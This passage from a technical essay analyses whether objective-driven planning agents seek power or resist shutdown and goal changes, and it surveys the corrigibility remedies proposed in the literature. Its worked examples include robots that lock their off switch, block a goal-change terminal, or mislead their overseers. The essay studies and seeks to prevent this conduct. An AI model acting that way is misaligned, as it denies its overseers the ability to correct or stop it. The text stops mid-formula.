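LeCun is right about a robot that delivers one cup of coffee, but wrong about one with a standing goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, because that task never ends. His answer also doesn't cover how the robot behaves before the coffee arrives. Russell's argument concerns a robot that finds the best policy for the whole task, whereas an objective-driven agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The best-known mathematical results on power-seeking mostly concern agents that plan much further ahead.

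### Power and the vote over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the classical claim into theorems. One of its coauthors, Shah, had questioned what the coherence theorems prove. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. The world is always in one of finitely many states, each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and each state gives a reward. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much each step counts compared with the step before it.

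They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state $s$, imagine drawing a reward function $R$ at random, working out the best the agent could do from $s$, and averaging over many draws:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change its starting state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

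Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off gets the same reward forever, so its power is the average draw, 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. An agent that can choose among ten such states, each one step away, averages 10/11.

An agent's best choice depends on its rewards, so Turner and colleagues asked what holds for most reward functions. Suppose a robot can stay forever in one of three places: switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these places in six ways. A robot that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future goes to the place with reward 3, because rewards collected on the way don't affect that average. Being switched off has reward 3 in two of the six assignments, so the robot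 avoids it in the other four.

If an assignment of rewards makes being off the best option, swapping that reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen best. Each assignment that makes being off best therefore has its own partner that makes staying on best, so the first kind can't outnumber the second. Turner and colleagues proved this for any finite environment in which the agent can end up in different places and stay there. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one final screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of places where the game can go on. Most reward functions therefore make avoiding the ghost the best choice, though few of them resemble the game's score.

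The shutdown theorem assumes an optimal policy and an agent that values the distant future as much as the present. Turner and colleagues also have results for any discount rate, but these need a stricter symmetry, in which the options on one side contain an exact copy of the options on the other. They noted that an agent with a discount rate of 0 considers only the next state, so it is equally likely to favor either side if all rewards come from the same distribution. They also conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

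### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They considered any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a goal. Roughly, a rule is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one outcome to each of several others. One of their example rules takes a number from 1 to 6, picks outcome A if the number is 1, and otherwise picks B. The rule optimizes nothing, but five of its six settings lead to B. The result doesn't apply to a rule that always picks A, because changing the setting can't redirect it.

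For most settings, a retargetable decision rule leads to the larger set of outcomes, and an agent that stays on can usually reach more outcomes than one that is shut off. A goal-image planner is retargetable almost by definition, because its users redirect it by supplying another picture. The extended result also doesn't require the planner to find the best plan, so it fits the systems that have been built better than the original result does, provided that changing the goal changes what the planner does.

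Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) studied agents that learn their goals in training. Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes their argument that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has picked up some goal consistent with its training. Clark notes that the analysis is mathematical, not experimental. The argument has little bearing on a planner whose user supplies the goal, but it could matter for a critic, which learns its estimates.

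### What the philosophers dispute

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these theorems don't support fears of catastrophe. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve most goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might also pursue some power without going so far as to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that agents would go that far, and a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish it.

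The bank example doesn't apply to a planner like DINO-WM, whose objective includes nothing to weigh against the task unless someone adds guardrail costs. Thorstad also doubts that people would need to hard-code the goals of advanced systems, since language models already understand instructions well enough to reject absurd readings of them. That is a good reply about language models, but an objective-driven agent minimizes the cost function it has, whatever its designers meant. His point about degree does apply to such an agent, since a robot that locks its off switch for ten steps is far from taking over the world.

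One of his objections replaces the single state of being off with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, all of them harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there, so people could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems silly because the dreams are all much alike, then the number of states was already a poor guide to what an agent will do.

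For a goal-image planner, it makes sense to count only goals that someone might actually set. The robot's processor could count sheep in a thousand different ways, but they would all produce the same camera image, so together they make up at most one goal.

Thorstad also objects to counting rearranged rewards at all. If an agent values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it shuts itself down. Other arrangements of the same numbers would have led to different behavior, but that doesn't change what this agent does. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements, which the theorems don't show. Turner and colleagues conceded part of this, noting that some arrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

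Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, considered an agent with randomly chosen desires. According to Clark, Gallow found that such an agent is biased towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later, but is not more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark replies that the argument for self-preservation doesn't depend on random desires, because if a goal takes time to achieve, shutdown before then makes success less likely, whatever other goals the agent might have had. Clark concedes that this establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size.

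In 2025 Christian Tarsney accepted that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but argued that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it without knowing its goals. He concluded that the claim predicts little, except about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Counting goals at different horizons

Suppose a robot stands at the start of a corridor with ten rooms, where room $k$ is $k$ steps away. An operator is about to switch it off permanently. The robot can let this happen or set off down the corridor, where nobody can switch it off. It has one goal, drawn at random from eleven equally likely possibilities: being off, or reaching one of the ten rooms. Its planner considers only whether the robot reaches its goal within $H$ steps.

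With $H = 1$, the planner looks ahead only as far as room 1. If the goal is room 1, it prefers the corridor, and if the goal is to be off, it accepts shutdown. For the other nine goals, no one-step plan succeeds, so it is indifferent between the corridor and shutdown.

| Horizon $H$ | Goals that favor avoiding shutdown | Goals that favor shutdown | Indifferent | Chance of avoiding shutdown if a coin breaks ties |
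|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 91% |

At $H = 10$ the count is ten to one, as Turner and colleagues' argument would predict. At $H = 1$ the count is tied, as in their case of an agent that cares only about the next state. The planner is still retargetable at a short horizon, but only among goals within that horizon. For example, changing the goal from room 7 to room 8 doesn't affect the behavior of a planner that looks five steps ahead.

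If each step down the corridor adds a penalty of 0.01 and failing to reach the goal adds a penalty of 1, the indifferent planners let the operator switch them off, since walking would only increase their total penalty. Shutdown is then optimal for ten of the eleven goals at $H = 1$, six at $H = 5$ and one at $H = 10$.

Discounting shrinks the value of a distant goal but never reduces it to zero, as a limited horizon does. If each extra step halves a room's value, so that reaching room $k$ is worth $0.5^k$, room 10 is worth about 0.001, and the robot still prefers the corridor whichever of the ten rooms is its goal. But if each step also carries a penalty of 0.01, discounted in the same way, only rooms 1 to 6 are worth walking to. Steep discounting can therefore work much like a short horizon, but only because the robot has some other penalty to weigh against the distant goal.

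An accurate critic removes the horizon's effect. A robot that has taken one step towards room 8 will reach it, whereas one that is off never will, so ten goals count against shutdown and one for it at any $H$. A critic trained only on trips to the first four rooms might rate the other six as unreachable. At $H = 1$, four goals would then count against shutdown, one would count for it, and six would count neither way.

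The distance in a goal-image planner's cost can serve as a critic even if no critic was trained. If the goal is an image of room 8 and the robot is eight rooms away, switching it off leaves it eight rooms away, while moving one room closer leaves it seven away. So even a planner that minimizes distance only one step ahead will choose to keep the robot on. This works only if latent distances reflect the robot's actual distance from its goal, and they often don't.

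People don't assign goals at random, and the theorems don't show that they do. This could make the count worse than ten to one, because hardly anyone gives a robot the task of being off, and almost every useful task requires the robot to keep running until it finishes. It could also make the count better if most tasks finish within a few steps, since most robots would then lose little when an operator waits a moment before pressing the button.

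However, one of the philosophers' objections is weaker here than in the general case. Rearranging an agent's rewards usually produces agents that nobody built, but users give the same planner many different goals. One could estimate how often it would avoid its off switch over a year of actual tasks, without assuming anything about random goals.

The theorems also do not show that a learned planner is optimal. A planner that searches badly could fail to avoid shutdown even when its objective favors doing so.

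### On the way to the coffee

A robot that replans faces its choice more than once. Suppose Russell's robot is ten steps from the coffee, and at each step there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off. It can spend one step locking the switch, after which nobody can switch it off. Its planner looks five steps ahead, using a world model that includes the switch. The cost of a predicted future is 0 if the robot gets the coffee within those five steps and 1 if not, and the planner averages this cost over possible futures. When no plan reaches the coffee in time, the robot keeps walking.

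| Steps left to the coffee | Chance of coffee within five steps if it keeps walking | If it locks the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 96.1% | 99% |

When the robot is five steps from its goal, locking the switch first would take six steps in all, one more than it plans ahead, so it keeps walking. At four steps away, both fit within its horizon, and it locks the switch. A planner that looked eleven steps ahead would have locked it at the start. The short horizon only delays the lock, but the delay gives the operator a working switch for the first six steps.

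In this example, a horizon of three is enough to make the robot eventually lock the switch, which it does two steps before the coffee. With a horizon of two, it never gains by locking, because locking would leave only one safe step.

LeCun said the drive to stay on would end with the task. It also starts only when the goal comes within the planning horizon, and when it ends depends on the cost function. If the cost function measures only whether a delivery has been made, being switched off afterwards makes no difference to the robot. If it measures the distance to a goal image of a robot holding a cup, and the robot would drop the cup without power, the planner still has a reason to keep the robot on after the cup is in its hand.

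### Planning on more than one level

A longer horizon makes predictions worse and the search harder. Hierarchical planning avoids some of this by using two or more world models that work on different timescales. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a system called HWM, which works as follows:

1. A learned encoder compresses a stretch of ordinary actions into a short list of numbers, a macro-action.
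2. The high-level world model predicts the state after a whole macro-action in one jump.
3. The high-level planner searches for a few macro-actions that lead to the goal.
4. The first state it predicts becomes a subgoal for the low-level planner, which searches for ordinary actions that reach it.
5. Both planners plan again as new observations arrive.

This structure was added to three existing world models. The table gives horizons as numbers of predictions, and the number of simulation steps a prediction covers varies. For the T-shaped block, each ordinary prediction covers five steps. In the maze, an ordinary prediction covers one step and a macro-action covers ten.

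| Task | Flat planner's horizon | High-level horizon | Low-level horizon | Success, flat | Success, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block, goal 25 steps away | 5 | 2 | 5 | 84% | 89% |
| T-shaped block, 50 steps | 10 | 4 | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| T-shaped block, 75 steps | 15 | 5 | 5 | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 9–12 cells away | 200 | 35 | 10 | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, 13–16 cells | 250 | 47 | 10 | 44% | 83% |
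| Real robot arm, moving a cup | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 70% |

(A separate comparison in the same paper puts the flat planner at 63% in the hardest mazes, so the gain there may be smaller.)

For the block 75 steps away, the flat planner's horizon covered the whole task, but it still failed 83% of the time. Condition 5 depends on how far ahead the predictions and the search work well, which can be much less than the horizon in the planner's settings. In the hardest mazes, the high-level planner planned 470 steps ahead, nearly twice as far as the flat planner, and succeeded more often. With the real arm, two macro-actions together spanned at most four seconds in training, so its planner probably plans only a few seconds ahead.

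The arm experiment also shows that hierarchy helps with detours. To move a cup, the arm has to go down and grasp it first, which can take it further from the goal image. The flat planner never managed this. When the researchers gave it a picture of the grasp as an intermediate goal, it succeeded 80% of the time, so its world model was good enough and its search was the problem. HWM found its own intermediate goals. A planner that can find this detour might also find the detour that disables a switch, but nobody tested this.

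Subgoals from a high-level planner can also lead a low-level planner to avoid shutdown when the final goal is beyond its horizon. Suppose the goal in the corridor example is room 10 and each macro-action covers five rooms. Room 10 is too far away for a low-level planner that looks five steps ahead, so without a subgoal it is indifferent to shutdown. The high-level planner finds that two macro-actions reach the goal and sets room 5 as a subgoal. The low-level planner can reach room 5 only if it stays on, so it now avoids shutdown.

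*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) extends the approach by giving each level its own latent space. One prediction covers 5 simulation steps at the lowest level, 10 at the second, 20 at the third and 40 at the fourth. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, success rose from 18% with a flat planner to 73% with three levels, which also used less computation, but was 63% with four levels.

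Part of the gain came from a better measure of distance. Zhang and colleagues mapped the distance from each place in the maze to a fixed point. At the lowest level, the distance was nearly the same everywhere except close to that point, so a planner using it would have little to guide it until the goal was near. At higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors. A flat planner without high-level planning reached 31% success in the best case when only the space in which it measured distance to the goal was changed.

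Planning further ahead also requires longer recordings. Zhang and colleagues needed clips of at least 61 steps to train three levels and 121 to train four. Their recordings of the T-shaped block averaged 125 steps, so the four-level model could use only 14% as many clips as the flat one, and both the three-level and four-level planners did badly on that task. *FF-JEPA* (2026) instead describes a planner that learns subgoals from demonstrations and needs no goal image, though its preliminary tests covered only the block. Such a planner would probably not propose disabling a switch unless a demonstrator had done it.

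The level that predicts furthest ahead may keep the least detail. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a second dot moved around the rooms and jumped to a random place every 35 steps or so. Higher levels kept the agent's position but gradually lost the dot's, because they couldn't predict it that far ahead. An operator who might press a button at any moment is just as hard to predict, so a high-level model might leave out the operator too. But the dot never affected the agent, whereas a robot that someone switches off stops moving. A model that has to predict the robot's position would predict it better if it kept track of anything that can stop the robot.

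## Replacing the cost at run time and the incentive to prevent it

Omohundro's chess robot resists anyone who tries to make it play checkers as well. Operators can replace a goal-image planner's whole objective by supplying a new picture, but the planner might still gain by stopping them. Whether it would depends on how it scores a future in which its goal is different.

### One switch, scored three ways

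Suppose a warehouse robot has a cart of ten parts, and its current cost adds 1 for every part that isn't on shelf A at the end. An operator is walking to a terminal to change the goal to shelf B, which would put all ten parts on B. The robot could first park a trolley in front of the terminal to keep the operator away until the parts are on shelf A. This detour would add 1 to the cost.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal and assumes it will keep acting on that goal. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but predicts that a new goal would change its later actions. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have then.

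| Agent | Cost of leaving the terminal alone | Cost of blocking it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0 | 1 | Leaves it alone |
| Realistic | 10 | 1 | Blocks it |
| Hedonistic | 0 | 1 | Leaves it alone |

Omohundro's argument about goal preservation therefore requires the agent to predict how a change of goal would affect its later behavior and to judge that behavior by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will never modify itself in a way that does worse by its original goal. (An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), had shown only that some optimal policy leaves the goal alone.) Their proof covers agents that rewrite their own goals, and a footnote sets aside changes made by someone else. The same calculation applies to those changes, however, because the scores depend on which goal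 is in force later, not on who set it. They also noted that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly specified goal.

The hedonistic robot leaves the terminal alone only because shelf B is as easy to fill as shelf A. If B had room for only six parts, the switch would leave a cost of 4, so the robot would block the terminal at a cost of 1. If A had room for only seven parts and B had room for all ten, keeping the present goal would leave a cost of 3. The robot would then gain by getting the operator to make the switch, as long as doing so added a cost of less than 3.

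A hedonistic agent does even better with a goal that anything satisfies. Everitt and colleagues described a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It may then play badly, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive so that it can keep its perfect score.

### What a fixed-sequence planner predicts

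A planner like DINO-WM's might consider a fixed action sequence that takes the cart to shelf A and unloads it. The world model may correctly predict that the operator will reach the terminal and that the text on the screen will change, but it still predicts ten parts on shelf A because the sequence unloads them there. Leaving the terminal alone has a predicted cost of 0 and blocking it has a predicted cost of 1, so this planner is ignorant in Everitt's sense, and would be even if its model were perfect. Once the operator has changed the goal, the robot plans again and takes the parts to shelf B.

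Later work defends this kind of ignorance as a deliberate design. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) called an agent time-inconsistency-ignoring if it plans as though it will choose all its future actions according to its present reward function. They showed that such an agent has no reason to influence its reward function if that function does not directly affect the rest of the world and the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed.

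Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes a square where a user corrects the function. On other squares, the agent can change the rewards itself.

- An agent that maximizes whatever reward it will observe sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds.
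- One that anticipates the correction and judges it by the present reward avoids the user and collects rocks.
- One that ignores future changes neither avoids the user nor touches the rewards, and ends up collecting diamonds.

A robot that doesn't know the terminal can change its goal also has no reason to protect the terminal. If the shortest route to the shelf runs over the terminal's cable, the planner won't count a garbled goal against that route. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues concluded that the choice between a robot that knows this and one that doesn't depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

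A planner can be indifferent to a new goal and still resist shutdown. The block-pushing robot described earlier also planned over fixed sequences, and it still knocked its stop button away. The way operators install a new goal can also give the planner a reason to resist it. Suppose that loading a new goal freezes the motors long enough to leave three parts unplaced, and that the world model has learned to predict a freeze when someone uses the terminal. Blocking the terminal then adds 1 to the planner's cost but avoids adding 3. It would be safer to load new goals without stopping the robot.

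Engineers also have reasons to make planners less ignorant of their own later choices. A planner that predicted those choices could avoid the mistake of the robot that never lifted its cup, but the planner would become realistic if its predictions covered changes of goal.

The same could happen by accident in a hierarchical planner. Suppose a high-level action stands for a whole errand, such as "put the parts away", and the high-level model learned how errands end from recordings in which operators sometimes changed the goal halfway. The model would predict parts on shelf B whenever an operator reaches the terminal. High-level actions that encode the actual movements, like those in HWM, make this less likely.

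### Critics trained across switches

A critic can make the planner account for a future goal switch even if the planner searches only over fixed sequences. Suppose the horizon ends before the robot reaches any shelf, so the critic has to estimate the final cost from a state in which the operator is approaching the terminal. In three out of ten recordings of such states, the operator changed the goal to B and all ten parts went there. What the critic learns depends on how its designers compute the training target.

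| Training target | Critic's estimate with the operator approaching | Agent it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened, scored by the present cost | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Realistic |
| What actually happened, scored by the cost in force at the time | 0 | Hedonistic |
| The best the robot could have done under the present cost | 0 | Ignorant |

With the first target, the robot blocks the terminal because a cost of 1 is less than a cost of 3. It would do so whenever a switch followed the operator's approach in more than 10% of recordings. The planner doesn't have to predict the switch, since the critic already assigns a cost to the operator's approach.

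Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention a similar difference between two families of learning algorithms. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning learns from the best action available. In terms of cost, if $c$ is the cost of one step and $s'$ is the state that follows it, their targets for a critic $TC$ are

$$\text{SARSA: } c + TC(s', a'_{\text{taken}}) \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } c + \min_{a'} TC(s', a')$$

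Some versions of SARSA may therefore anticipate changes of goal, while Q-learning may ignore them. LeCun's critic learns from costs recorded some time after each state, so it belongs with SARSA. It becomes realistic or hedonistic depending on whether the designers rescore old recordings when the goal changes. They could avoid both outcomes by cutting each recording at the moment of a switch, so that the critic for shelf A is never trained on a trip that ended at B because an operator changed the goal.

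### A configurator that learns

Because LeCun wants the intrinsic cost closed to outside modification, operators can change the agent's behavior only through the configurator. If the configurator is a simple program that copies the operator's request, the planner behaves as described above. A learned configurator has its own training objective, so the question of whether the agent would try to preserve its goals applies to that objective instead.

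If the configurator's training rewards it for lowering the weighted cost that the agent records, the easiest way to do so is to put all the weight on terms the agent already satisfies, or to set every weight to zero. This is the hedonistic failure again. If the training instead rewards it for filling shelf A over many months, an operator who overrides it lowers its score. To prevent this, it could give the planner the goal "trolley in front of the terminal", and a planner with no incentive to preserve its own goals would carry this out like any other task. The classical argument for goal preservation then applies to the configurator, even though it doesn't apply to the planner.

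### Compensating the agent for the switch

Agents that anticipate a switch need some other remedy. Utility indifference goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which imagines someone with a finger on a detonator in case an AI defects. The AI could take control of the detonator, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator works.

Indifference works by adding an offset to the second objective, the one that takes over after the switch, so that both are equally good at their best. In terms of cost, the robot would minimize $C_A$ if nobody makes the switch and $C_B + \theta$ if somebody does, where

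$$\theta = \min C_A - \min C_B$$

If shelf B has room for only six parts, $\min C_B$ is 4 and $\theta$ is −4, so the total after a switch is 0 and the robot has no reason to add 1 to its total by blocking the switch. If shelf A has room for only seven parts and shelf B for all ten, $\theta$ is 3. The robot's total is 3 whether or not the switch happens, so it has no reason to seek a switch.

Someone has to estimate the offset and add it to the cost. Say a critic estimates that the best possible cost on shelf B is 6, while the planner finds a plan that costs 4. With $\theta$ at −6, the total after a switch is −2, so the robot gains by causing the switch. The LessWrong page *Utility indifference* also reports that researchers now believe this version is flawed. They are suspicious of it because $\theta$ contains the negative of the second utility function.

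Other versions have gaps too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines one that compensates the agent only for what it would expect once it has reached the button. Such an agent may still go around the button or turn itself into an agent without one. *Human Control* (2023) points out that an indifferent agent plans as though the shutdown instruction could never come, so it has no reason to maintain equipment that only matters in a shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims that an added safety layer meets six requirements, but only under listed conditions, including physical design measures.

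According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), making an agent indifferent to an event is, in a certain sense, equivalent to making it act as if the event were certain not to happen. A fixed-sequence planner already acts as if its goal will not change, so adding an offset to its cost would help little.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a different adjustment, in which the agent can refuse any update without penalty. Each plan is then valued as if the agent refused, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. With $\delta = 0.1$, the robot's plans compare as follows.

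| Plan | Present cost, realistic agent | Hudson's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelf, refuse the switch | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the shelf, accept the switch | 10 | −0.1 |
| Block the terminal, refuse | 1 | 1 |
| Block the terminal, accept | 1 | 0.9 |

The robot goes to the shelf and accepts the switch, because it has no reason to block a switch it can refuse, and the bonus removes its reason to refuse. Hudson's agent judges one action at a time, so it accounts for the future only through the estimated value of refusing. The method also requires blocking to have at least some cost. Hudson reports that it produced the intended behavior in small grid worlds. An instruction in the prompt also sharply reduced how often language models obscured their reasoning to avoid being shut down. For a fixed-sequence planner, the score for refusing is just its ordinary cost, so the designers would have to add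 only the bonus and a switch that takes effect only if the planner accepts it.

### Doubt about the goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers an agent that allows for error in its estimate of utility. The warehouse robot's cost would then be the number of parts that are not on the shelf the operator wants, whether that is A or B. The planner would average this cost over its probabilities for A and B, and treat the operator's request as evidence about which one it is.

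Suppose the robot gives B a probability of 10%, and the operator asks for B only if B is right. If the robot leaves the terminal alone, it learns the answer and finishes with a cost of 0. If it blocks the terminal, the expected cost is 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2. The robot therefore has a reason to let the operator speak, even without an offset.

The result depends on how reliable the robot believes the operator is. Suppose an operator who wants A asks for B by mistake 5% of the time. After a request for B, the probability that the operator wants B is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%, so the robot complies. If the mistake rate is 30%, the probability is only 27%, and the robot continues to shelf A. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this reliability from its own data, because it never observes the true goal, so designers have to specify it. They add that such an agent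 also has a reason to seek more information, possibly even by forcefully interrogating the user. Clark notes that, according to the original paper, the result also depends on whether the agent has other sources of information, because an agent that does might disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

This remedy changes the architecture more than the others. The operator supplies evidence about a permanent cost instead of replacing the cost. Clark argues that an agent is uncertain about its objective only if its designers make the objective an unknown quantity in its calculations. A planner with one goal image has no uncertainty about its goal.

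### Keeping some costs apart

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind Elliott Thornley's result that many agents seem to favor preventing shutdown. One is that the agent uses backward induction, working out what it would choose later and planning accordingly, which fixed-sequence planners don't do. Another is that the agent doesn't care whether someone has manipulated its shutdown button, only about what happens afterward. A guardrail cost on manipulation would break that assumption.

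Thornley's own remedy gives the agent incomplete preferences. As Hudson describes it, the agent compares only futures of the same length, so it never gives anything up to make its own future longer. Suppose the warehouse robot places one part per step for ten steps, an operator may switch it off after the third, and blocking the off switch takes one step.

| How long the robot runs | Cost if it leaves the switch alone | Cost if it blocks the switch |
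|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 7 | 8 |
| Ten steps | 0 | 1 |

With a single cost and an even chance of shutdown, leaving the switch alone has an average cost of 3.5. Blocking the switch guarantees ten steps at a cost of 1, so the robot blocks it. If the planner compares plans only within each row, leaving the switch alone is better in both rows, so the robot does that.

The designers would have to write a separate cost for each possible running time and keep the planner from adding them up. They would also need a rule for choosing between two plans when each has the lower cost at a different running time, since an ordinary search for the lowest cost can't choose between them. Hudson objects that the approach can hurt performance, and that it treats a tiny chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Thornley's proposal concerns shutdown, but designers could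 also write a separate cost for each time at which a goal might change.

### Ranking the costs

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five, weighted so that they rank in strict order. From the top, they are deference to people, preserving their access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact, and a task reward with an upper limit. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a single-round version of the off-switch game. For longer tasks, the probability of violating a safety property stays bounded even if the agent learned each reward with some error and plans imperfectly.

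In the shelf example, the task cost can't exceed 10. Suppose blocking the terminal scores 1 for lost access, with a weight of 20. Blocking then costs 21, including a task cost of 1, while accepting the switch costs 10, so the robot leaves the terminal alone. But a learned score might give a trolley parked in front of the terminal only 0.02, since it looks like ordinary warehouse work. Blocking would then cost 1.4, and the robot would do it. The score must exceed 0.45 for the robot to leave the terminal clear. Nayebi's bound allows for errors in the learned scores, measured by their average size, but a planner's search favors plans on which the error is large.

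*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that finite weights aren't enough, and that obeying a shutdown instruction must outrank any amount of task performance. A hard guardrail enforces this priority in a planner, but the guardrail needs the same score to recognize forbidden plans.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker has modified, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Certification becomes feasible over a finite horizon, which covers a single plan but not a robot that keeps replanning for years.

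### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would remove the task from the objective. He told Rob Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that an AI's sole objective should be deference to its human operators, with no moral values alongside it. He argues that any second goal, even a good one, gives the agent a reason to resist correction.

The robot's cost would then measure how well the operators can direct and correct the robot, with no term for any shelf. The robot would fill shelf A because they asked it to. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) suggests using a formal measure of corrigibility as a reward function in simulated training.

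The proposal requires more of the world model than any other remedy here, because the model has to represent the operators, what they know and their power to change the robot. The arguments about resisting shutdown also require this content. A planner needs it to evaluate the cost, but having it makes the planner dangerous if the cost is slightly wrong. For example, a cost that falls whenever an operator is ready to intervene might be lowest when the operator never leaves the terminal. Harms himself calls the approach "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow down AI development. He also said that almost nobody had tested it.

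### When a kind objective isn't enough

The kindness terms in LeCun's intrinsic cost might not be enough even if they worked as he intends. Clark argues that a correctly specified concern for human welfare wouldn't remove the incentive to manage the people who can override the agent. Killing people would defeat a goal defined by their welfare, but the agent could ensure that nobody ever uses the override without harming anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing what its overseers believe.

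Clark's argument starts from the expected loss from an override, $d = vL$, where $v$ is the probability that someone uses it and $L$ is the loss if they do. In the shelf example $L$ is 10. If $v$ is 0.2, the robot loses 2 on average, so any method of preventing the override, including a misleading message on the terminal's screen, is worthwhile if the robot loses less than 2 by using it.

A cost that adds up everyone's welfare counts the harm to manipulated overseers, but they are few. Clark assumes about 20,000 people in AI companies and regulators, out of 8.1 billion, or roughly 2.5 in a million. On these assumptions, the welfare cost would deter manipulation only if manipulating them gained the agent less than a few millionths of its goal. Clark says the headcount is stipulated, not measured. The result also assumes that welfare simply adds up and that the manipulation harms only the overseers.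 A campaign that misled the whole population would have a much higher welfare cost.

To close the gap, the designers could add a cost term for people's informed control over the agent. Clark thinks the term would have to cover everyone the agent affects, or work as a constraint that the agent may not trade against anything else. The argument about goal changes doesn't apply to a fixed-sequence planner, because the planner doesn't predict that those changes will affect its actions. It would apply if the planner used a critic trained across goal changes.

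The argument also fails, without any new term in the cost, for an agent that expects people to catch its mistakes. Suppose the robot misreads the shelf labels in one run out of five, which would put all ten parts in the wrong place, and the operator always notices. Leaving the terminal alone costs 0.2 × 10 = 2, from the chance of a switch. Blocking it costs 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 3, because nobody corrects the misread labels. The robot leaves the terminal alone, provided that its world model predicts its own errors. If better training reduces the misreadings to one run in twenty, blocking costs 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so the robot parks the trolley in front of the terminal.

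## Learned critics, fast policies and goals nobody wrote

When an operator gives the warehouse robot a new goal, the planner's cost changes immediately, but the robot's trained neural networks don't. Every objective-driven agent has a learned world model, and some also have a critic or an amortized policy. Any of these networks could violate condition 6 by steering behavior towards something other than the written cost.

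### Inner misalignment when people write the search

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a problem that arises when training produces an optimizer. Developers adjust a network until it does well on a training objective. The resulting network might itself search for options that score well on an objective represented inside it, and that inner objective may differ from the training objective. Inner misalignment is this kind of mismatch, in which a learned component pursues something other than its training objective. In the most worrying case, the network is a schemer of the kind Carlsmith described.

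The argument assumes that training produces a search, that training also sets the search's goal, and that more than one goal fits the training data. None of these assumptions applies to the planner in DINO-WM. Engineers wrote its search and a user supplies its goal, so training could not have given it a wrong goal. The assumptions may still hold for other parts of an agent.

| Part | Does it search when the agent acts? | Source of its aim |
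|---|---|---|
| Planner with a goal image | Yes, by a written procedure | The user |
| Planner with a learned critic | Yes, by a written procedure | Partly the designers, partly training |
| Policy that replaces the planner | Only if training produced a search | Training |
| World model | Nobody has shown that it does | Training, which rewards accurate prediction |

### A critic that supplies most of the score

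TD-MPC2 maximizes reward instead of minimizing cost. It scores a plan by adding the predicted rewards $R$ within the horizon $H$ to the critic's estimate $V$ of everything afterwards:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H V(z_H)$$

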